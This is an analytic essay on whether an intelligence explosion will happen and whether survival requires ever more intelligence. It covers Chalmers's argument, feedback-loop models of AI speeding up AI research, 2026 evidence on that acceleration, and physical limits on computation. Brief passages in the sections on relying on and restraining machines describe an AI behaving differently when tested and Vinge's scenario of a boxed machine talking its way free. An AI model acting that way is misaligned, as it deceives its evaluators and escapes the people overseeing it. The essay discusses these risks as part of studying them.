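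Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Having children is a method of creating human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine it to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limitation, because a more accurate copy wouldn't be more intelligent than the original. By contrast, engineers can improve a machine learning system by improving its learning algorithm or training it for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, which supports premise 2.

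Premise 3, the explosion itself, rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that a more intelligent designer can always design a proportionately more intelligent successor. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in about 48 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine is still more intelligent than its maker, yet the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

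Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expects gains to grow rather than shrink. He gives the example of Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage in ability over an average person let him design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. One success is weak evidence for growing gains, because many people as able as Turing have also designed nothing important. Whether gains grow or shrink also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one.

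Chalmers therefore shows how to do without a general measure. The argument needs only one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Other abilities will then grow too, but only if they correlate with programming ability. He finds such a correlation more plausible for science than for happiness, and calls the general question open. The question matters a great deal for survival, because if abilities in programming and physics grew explosively while the ability to settle disputes did not, a civilisation could become enormously more intelligent and yet be worse at what it most needed to do.

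Chalmers expects that if anything prevents an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be the motives of people or machines. People may decide not to build such machines or may stop others from doing so, and the machines may see no benefit in creating successors.

### The feedback loop

The proportionality thesis is hard to test because nobody can measure a 10% gain in intelligence. Researchers now ask the narrower question of whether each improvement to AI software would arrive sooner than the last if AI systems did all the work of improving it.

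Suppose that each time the total research on AI software doubles, the software's ability doubles r times. If r is 1.5, ability doubles whenever total research grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59. Each doubling of ability therefore takes 1.59 times as much research as the one before. But the software also does the research, and it is twice as productive after each doubling, so the next doubling takes 1.59/2, or about 80%, as long as the last.

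If r is exactly 1, each doubling of the software's ability takes twice as much research as the last, but the researchers are also twice as productive, so each doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Doublings come faster only if r is above 1, meaning that doubling the research more than doubles the software's ability.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes ten months.

| Doublings | Ability | Months if each takes 80% as long | Months if each takes as long | Months if each takes 25% longer |
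|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 34 | 50 | 82 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | 100 | 333 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 49 | 200 | 3,429 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 50 | never | never |

In the first case, the doubling times are 10, 8, 6.4 months and so on, which add up to 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into those 50 months, so this is hyperbolic growth with a finite-time singularity. Growth is also unbounded in the other two cases, but in the last one a millionfold improvement takes 286 years.

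In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a faster version, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion. If machines need two years of their own working time to double their speed, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Speed therefore grows exponentially in the machines' working time but hyperbolically in calendar time. Yudkowsky used this reasoning in 1996 to predict a singularity by 2021, a prediction he later withdrew.

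#### What breaks the series

In the 80% example, the 27th doubling would take less than a day. But AI researchers have to run experiments, and training a large model takes weeks or months however clever its designers are. If no doubling can take less than a month, the series follows the table for eleven doublings and then continues at one a month. There is no longer a singularity, but by then the software is already 2,048 times better, and it improves about 4,000-fold in every later year.

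Experiments also need computing power, which can't double just because the software has. If researchers and computing power matter equally, and the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling the researchers' productivity speeds up research by a factor of only 1.41, the square root of 2. With r at 1.5, each doubling then takes 1.59/1.41 times as long as the last, about 12% longer, so there is no explosion. Each doubling would be faster than the last only if r were above 2. But better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and better researchers waste fewer experiments.

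Finally, ideas tend to get harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb reported in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This does not rule out an explosion, because the feedback model already allows for each doubling to take more research than the last. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of effort, and the number of components on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same period, so r is about 5. For the US economy as a whole, the same economists found that research effort had grown about 23-fold since the 1930s. Productivity grew far less, so r was below 1. History therefore supports either answer, depending on whether AI software is more like chips or the economy as a whole.

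*Research is exploration*, an online discussion, argues that researchers learn from past experiments which new ones are worth running, and that this judgement goes out of date as the field moves on. A machine that made ten years of progress in one year would have to keep relearning what a good idea looks like, which may slow it further.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes from an index of scores on many tests, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5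 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but the analysis behind this conclusion is also missing from the public version.

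A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Cotra (2026) estimates its size in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.) Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If algorithms account for the whole speed-up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and experiments, so if the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find during a year of faster progress, which raises her rough estimate to ten times.

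Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which agrees surprisingly well with Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and Cotra's figure depends on how much weight she gives to computing power. If both figures are roughly right, researchers who work ten times faster produce only twice the progress, so other constraints do slow research down.

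The amount of code a company writes is a worse guide. As METR researcher Thomas Kwa notes, faster coding helps little where the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half a researcher's time and nothing can shorten the other half, a machine that wrote all the code instantly would at most double that researcher's output.

#### Choosing experiments

Whether the loop can run on limited computing power depends partly on how well AI systems choose experiments. To measure this, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Everyone had 40 hours on one chip and the same AI assistant to write the code, so they could differ only in which experiments they chose and what they concluded from them. A model that reached the best expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 would count as twice as efficient.

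The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the price. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores, regardless of how long they took to reach them, have doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. The speed at which models reach an expert's result is therefore improving much faster than before, while the quality of their best results is still improving at the old pace.

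Jaffe and Sherburn also put the three-month doubling time into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. This raised the model's probability from 51% to 88% that better experimental judgement alone could sustain ever faster progress. They call this substitution naive, and it uses the trend that accelerated rather than the one that did not. The problems they used were also easy to check and gave quick feedback, unlike much real research.

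Models do worse on tasks that have no easily calculated score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, points in the same direction. It finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. This may be enough for an explosion in AI software, much of which has measurable results, but it gives less reason to hope that AI will supply good judgement in time.

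#### How far the loop has closed

People are still involved in AI research. METR (2026) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate this research, though it was substantially better than earlier models at tasks with checkable answers.

We also can't infer from the faster pace what will happen next. Both METR's index and the TasteVal trend fit one steady rate before late 2025 and a higher steady rate afterwards. An explosion requires the rate to keep rising, and a single year at double speed could be the start of that, a permanent step up, or a burst that fades. Cotra says that superintelligence within a year would follow only if the acceleration compounds.

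Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to take over AI research. In their 2025 scenario, AI 2027, this happens during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this figure to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their forecast dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

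METR's report led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecasts a great deal in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They attribute 80% of the extra speed to AI, which gives a pace of about 1.7 times normal and puts progress five months ahead of the scenario. They now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as a system that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

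These forecasters have studied the question longer than almost anyone, but they shifted their forecasts by a year or more because of one estimate, most of whose evidence is hidden. Another estimate could lead them to shift back. We still have to take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion within a few years, because machines are already helping to design better machines, which is the first stage of Good's process.

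### Supply and demand

Even if Good was right and the explosion comes, it wouldn't follow that survival requires more intelligence. Let S(t) be the intelligence available to a civilisation at time t, counting its people, institutions and machines, and let R(t) be the survival requirement, as before. The singularity thesis is a forecast of S, while the argument about survival is a claim about R. None of Chalmers's three premises mentions danger, and the machines in his argument become more intelligent because their makers can improve them.

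If a machine improved itself until it understood all of mathematics, and did nothing else, S would rise enormously but R would stay the same. Survival would not require the extra intelligence.

The supply of intelligence can create a demand for it, however, if the machines or their owners become rivals. Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the singularity because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage. A country that banned the research would only ensure that someone else developed the technology first. Chalmers discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, and they reached the same conclusion. They expected the government to see superhuman AI as a risk, but a foreign power's superhuman AI as a much greater one.

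In that situation, each country needs more intelligence because the others may be acquiring it, as in the races among primates. R rises because S does. This mechanism could push the requirement past the human level within years, and most other versions of the argument about survival lack one that could. But it raises the requirement only for those who have to compete, and people could respond by matching the machines, relying on some of them or restraining them.

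#### Matching the machines

Vinge hoped that people might keep up by combining with computers, an approach he called intelligence amplification. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Organisers later held such tournaments, and for some years a good team could beat the best program. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

The same will probably happen elsewhere if machines keep improving and brains don't. Chalmers expects any enhancement built around a biological brain to be limited in speed, and perhaps in structure. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 19,000 years of human thinking in a week. People could keep up only by becoming machines, and opinions differ on whether that would count as human survival.

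Humans may not have to keep up with machines more intelligent than they are. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Rabbits have never come close to matching human intelligence, and there are still hundreds of millions of them, so a species can live beside a superior intelligence without matching it. Chimpanzees are far more intelligent than rabbits, but they are endangered. The survival of both animals depends on what humans want from them and their land, and on how fast they breed. Humans breed slowly and live on land that a machine might want for other purposes, so the comparison isn't comforting.

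#### Relying on them

A civilisation could also meet a higher requirement for intelligence with machines that work for it. Individual people would need no more intelligence than before, just as few people need to know how to run a power station. But they would need to know that the machines actually served their interests.

Patients face a milder version of this problem when they choose a surgeon. They can't judge the technique, but they can look at the results of earlier operations. That works because failures are visible, most surgeons aren't trying to deceive anyone, and a hospital can learn from a death. It works less well if a system behaves differently when tested, or if its first serious failure leaves no chance to learn from it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research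 are already getting harder to measure as they improve.

Chalmers suggests giving the first systems values like ours, so that they create successors with the same values. Small errors could build up over the generations. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its values intact, the values would have about a 62% chance of surviving the 48 generations in the earlier example. At 99.9%, the chance would be about 95%. An explosion that takes many generations therefore requires much more reliability than a single machine does, unless later generations can find and repair earlier errors.

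#### Restraining them

Restraining a superhuman machine once it is built may take nearly as much intelligence as the machine has. Vinge asked us to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. Over years of our own time, he argued, we could surely think of "helpful advice" that would also set us free. He also expected that any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer unsafe machines.

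Delaying the machine's construction takes much less intelligence, because inspectors don't have to outwit a system that doesn't exist, and they can look for chips and power stations. Limits on the pace of AI, like those companies began to discuss in 2026, would work this way. They would slow the growth in S, and with it the growth in R that rivalry causes. Vinge's claim that a ban merely hands the lead to someone else assumes that rivals can't check on one another. Nuclear weapons also offer a compelling advantage, yet most countries that could have built them haven't.

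AI may be harder to limit in the long run. The most capable models need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, which are difficult to hide. But better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer chips each year. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. Those chips could fit in a basement and would be harder for inspectors to find than a few enormous buildings.

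## Whether physics and mathematics set a ceiling

Premise 5 is that nothing caps the growth of complexity or of the intelligence needed to cope with it. Physics very probably caps both, and unlike a limit on the pace of AI, these caps don't depend on people agreeing to them. But they are so far above today's levels that they rule out few of the argument's predictions for the next few thousand years.

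### Running out of atoms

If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The essayist Holden Karnofsky points out in *This Can't Go On* that our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and it would take far longer than 8,200 years to reach another large galaxy. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as big as today's. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach the same limit within about 250 years.

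One objection is that value can grow without more matter, since a good song uses no more atoms than a bad one. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky responds by imagining that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person, and that each second of that person's year is worth as much as the world's current annual output. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be some 20 billion times better still. He concedes that this isn't a mathematical proof, but he sees no good reason to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another 10,000 years.

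On Earth, waste heat would stop the growth of energy use much earlier. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, as Balbi and Lingam (2024) note in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. This now adds only 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have released. But if energy use grew by 2% a year from today's level, their formula gives 6 °C of warming from waste heat alone in about 315 years and 42 °C in about 425. Warming of 6 °C might make the world's ecosystems collapse, and 42 °C could cause the planet to lose much of its water. At 1% growth, warming would reach those levels in about 630 and 840 years.

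The benefit of solar power is limited because panels absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected back into space. At 2% growth, even perfect panels would delay the 6 °C of warming by only about 60 years.

Energy use on Earth can't keep growing exponentially for even a thousand years. This limit doesn't cap intelligence, because people could move their computers into space or get more thinking out of each joule.

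### How much a kilogram can compute

The physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state, so the information has to go somewhere else. If it goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, that is heat. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the 20 watts that run a human brain could pay for nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

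Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A step that swaps 0 and 1 loses no information, because a second swap undoes it, so in principle it need not release any heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in such reversible steps. But a survivor that keeps learning about its surroundings will eventually fill its memory and have to erase something.

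Physics also limits speed. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A one-kilogram computer that could convert its entire mass into energy for computing would perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. In a volume of one litre, it could store about 10^31 bits. Lloyd warns that engineers may never get close to these figures. The figures still show how much room there is. Kurzweil (2002) estimated in *The Intelligent Universe* that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations a second, less than a trillion-trillionth of what that one kilogram could do.

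The Bekenstein bound limits storage more generally. The information inside a sphere can't exceed an amount proportional to the sphere's radius times the energy in it. Adding energy raises the limit until the contents collapse into a black hole, which holds the most information a sphere of its size can. For a sphere with a radius of one metre, the maximum is about 10^70 bits.

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied similar limits to the observable universe. Since the Big Bang, it can have performed no more than 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, excluding any bits stored in gravity. He also notes that an exact simulation of the universe would need at least as many bits as the universe has. No survivor can therefore hold a complete model of everything around it.

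### Growing at the speed of light

A civilisation that needs more matter can spread out, but no faster than light. After t years it can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. The volume of that sphere grows with t³, so doubling the time multiplies the volume by eight.

Cubic growth is unbounded, but its percentage rate keeps falling. After t years of expansion, the volume grows by 3/t a year, which is 30% at 10 years, 2% at 150 and 0.03% at 10,000. An economy that needed 2% more matter every year would outgrow its supply before long, even if it expanded as fast as physics allows.

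Kurzweil expected intelligent machines to saturate the solar system during the twenty-second century. Computing capacity was growing at least a thousandfold every decade, and 300 years at that rate would multiply it by 10^90, which is Lloyd's number of bits in the universe. Kurzweil concluded that intelligence could fill the universe within 300 years. He admitted that this would need a way around the speed of light, such as wormholes, and called that part a conjecture. Without one, the machines could travel at most 300 light-years in that time, too short a distance to reach the matter his projected computer would need, since our galaxy alone is about 100,000 light-years across.

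Even cubic growth won't last if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as it seems to be doing. If the acceleration continues unchanged, galaxies beyond about 18 billion light-years recede so quickly that nothing we send now will ever reach them. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman calculated how much energy a civilisation could ever gather from within that distance. They imagined machines that fly out at almost the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Only an eighth of the volume is close enough for the beams to get back, and the expansion weakens the returning energy by a factor of eight on average. That leaves one part in 64 of the energy, enough to process about 1.35 × 10^120 bits over the whole future.

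Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. A rough check supports this. Lloyd generously estimated that all the world's computers performed 10^31 operations over two years, around 2001. If that amount doubled every two years, it would reach 10^120 in about 590 years.

### Whether anyone could think for ever

A finite supply of energy might be enough for endless thought if each thought used less energy than the last. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to do this in 1979. He assumed that life could move from flesh and blood to any suitable material, and that a creature at half the temperature would think half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

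Suppose a creature's first million thoughts use one unit of energy, and it halves its temperature after every million thoughts. Each million then uses half as much energy as the last, so the creature could think forever without using more than two units in total. But a colder creature gets rid of its waste heat more slowly, so it would have to hibernate for a growing share of the time, and each million thoughts would take four times as long as the last. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could live like this forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

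Krauss and Starkman raised several objections in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. The sleepers need an alarm clock, and any alarm clock uses energy and will eventually break. A finite memory fills up, and erasing it releases heat. Quantum mechanics also puts a gap between a finite machine's lowest energy level and the next. Once the machine is so cold that its thermal energy is far below that gap, it can no longer change state and so can't think.

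Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted the last objection only for digital life. He imagined a living cloud of dust grains that communicate through electric and magnetic forces. As the cloud expands, each grain gains possible states, so the gap never appears and the memory can keep growing. According to *Scientific Eschatology*, he had also suggested storing memories in the angles between stars.

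Neither kind of life can survive forever if dark energy, which causes the universe's expansion to accelerate, has a constant density. In that case space has a minimum temperature, a few times 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. Starting from body temperature, the creature in the example could halve its temperature about 106 times before reaching that minimum. After that, every million thoughts would use the same amount of energy, so a finite store would run out.

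If dark energy slowly weakens instead, the minimum temperature may keep falling. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, found that Dyson's scheme then works in a wide range of cases. Memory would still be finite, because the expansion carries away the matter needed to build more, so a mind could think forever but would have to keep forgetting. In 2025 the DESI survey of galaxies reported hints that dark energy is weakening. The question is still open, but Krauss and Starkman's other objections would remain even if it is. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* agrees with them that an eternal civilisation appears impossible even in principle, and considers how a doomed civilisation might send messages to later ones.

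If nothing can survive for ever, no amount of intelligence is enough to do so, and it makes no sense to ask how much is needed. The death of the universe does not change how much intelligence is needed to survive for a thousand years, or even a billion.

### What extra intelligence can predict

All these limits apply to S, the intelligence a civilisation can have. The requirement, R, might stop rising much sooner, because beyond some point extra intelligence may not help anyone survive.

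Weather forecasting is a good example. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. If the starting error is ε, it grows to εe^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast is useless once the error reaches some size Δ, which happens after

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

Making ε ten times smaller adds (ln 10)/λ to this time, however good the forecast already was. If errors double every two days, each tenfold gain in precision adds 6.6 days.

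| Starting error, as a share of the largest useful error | Length of forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 days |
| 1 in 100 | 13 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 40 days |
| 1 in 10^55 | 1 year |

If ten times the precision takes ten times the instruments and computing power, a civilisation with a million times our instruments and computing power could forecast the weather only about 40 days further ahead than we can. Real forecasts would improve even less, because errors in small gusts and eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms.

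Blind search also has diminishing returns. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) uses Lloyd's estimate that the universe could have performed about 10^120 operations (roughly 2^399) since the Big Bang. A blind search of that size through possible laws of nature could be sure of finding only those with a description shorter than about 400 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so doubling the computing power raises the limit by only one bit. Scientists do much better than blind search because they already know a lot about which laws are plausible.

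Many important things aren't chaotic on the timescales people care about. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Even without knowing when the next earthquake will come, an engineer can design a house that withstands it. Pilots correct their course as they fly, so they don't need to know every gust in advance.

Where chaos does apply, it makes intelligence less useful without reducing the danger. If a sea wall can hold back the worst storm, the town behind it doesn't need a better forecast, and the intelligence it needs to survive levels off. If no wall is high enough and nobody can leave in time, even enormous intelligence doesn't help, and the town's survival depends on luck.

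### Whether inventions run out

New technology is the main reason to expect new dangers, but there may be a limit to what can be invented. Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when it has come close to the greatest control over nature it could ever achieve. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and a mature civilisation has no important balls left to draw.

The Bekenstein bound implies that the number of possible inventions of any given size is finite. By Lloyd's figures, a kilogram of matter in a litre can be in about 2^(10^31) states, so there are at most that many designs for a one-kilogram, one-litre machine. That number has about 3 × 10^30 digits, and no civilisation could try all the designs. Technological maturity is plausible only because almost all of them are useless or trivially different from one another.

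If the number of possible inventions is finite, so is the number of kinds of danger they bring. A civilisation that had discovered every invention and protected itself against each danger would only have to maintain its defences. It might need the most intelligence before it reached this technological maturity, while it was still inventing things without knowing which would destroy it if it was unprepared.

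Rivals could keep competing even after there was nothing left to invent. Chess has had essentially the same rules for five centuries, and players are still getting better at it. But any finite game has a best way to play, and two players who both find it can't improve further. Most people find it for noughts and crosses as children, and every game between careful players is a draw. Working out the best way to play chess may be impossible for any physical computer. In that case, the limits of matter and energy would stop rivals from improving before they reached perfect play.

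### If the requirement passes the ceiling

The intelligence needed to survive could in principle exceed what physics allows. Suppose that complexity grows by 2% a year, the intelligence required grows in proportion, and all human brains together are just enough today. If we count intelligence crudely in operations per second, we can calculate when the requirement would exceed the most that a given mass could supply. The last column shows what the requirement would be on that date, as a multiple of today's, if it grew only with the logarithm of complexity.

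| Mass of the computer | Most operations per second | Years until a proportional requirement passes it | Logarithmic requirement by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 5 × 10^50 | 2,900 | 83 |
| The Earth | 3 × 10^75 | 5,800 | 165 |
| The Sun | 10^81 | 6,400 | 184 |
| The whole galaxy | 5 × 10^93 | 7,900 | 226 |

In the proportional case, turning an entire galaxy into a perfect computer instead of a single kilogram delays reaching the ceiling by only 5,000 years. In the logarithmic case, a civilisation needs just 226 times today's intelligence after nearly 8,000 years, which is still far below the ceiling. If the requirement levels off, it may never reach even that level. So the shape of f, the function that turns complexity into required intelligence, matters much more than the height of the physical ceiling.

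Complexity couldn't grow by 2% a year for that long, for the same reasons that the economy couldn't. Rivalry is a more realistic way for the intelligence needed to survive to pass the ceiling. Two rivals who need only match each other can never need more than the greatest intelligence possible. But attack may be easier than defence. If a defender needed ten times as much intelligence as the attacker, nobody could defend by intelligence alone against an attacker above a tenth of the ceiling.

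A survivor in that position would have to depend on buffers, copies, treaties or distance. In a universe whose expansion is accelerating, distance would eventually protect it well. Krauss and Starkman estimate that in a little over two trillion years, everything outside our local supercluster, the large cluster of galaxies that includes our own, will have faded from view. A settlement that far away would be beyond the reach of any rival here, however intelligent. Closer neighbours wouldn't have this protection, and if they had no other, their hazard rate would stay high until they were destroyed.

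The claim that survival requires intelligence to grow without bound can't be literally true in a finite region. Such a region can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states, which limits how complex a survivor's surroundings can become. For each set of surroundings that anyone could survive, some finite amount of intelligence is enough, and the requirement never exceeds the largest of these amounts. If dark energy stays constant, everything a survivor can ever encounter lies inside such a region. Only a universe in which the accessible region grows forever could avoid this limit.

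A supporter of the argument can drop "without bound" and lose very little. The weaker claim is that the intelligence needed to survive will rise far above the human level, and physical limits leave plenty of room for that. Kurzweil estimates that one human brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second, so a requirement a million times higher would be 10^22 calculations a second. No unaided person could meet it, but the one-kilogram computer could supply more than 10^28 times that amount.
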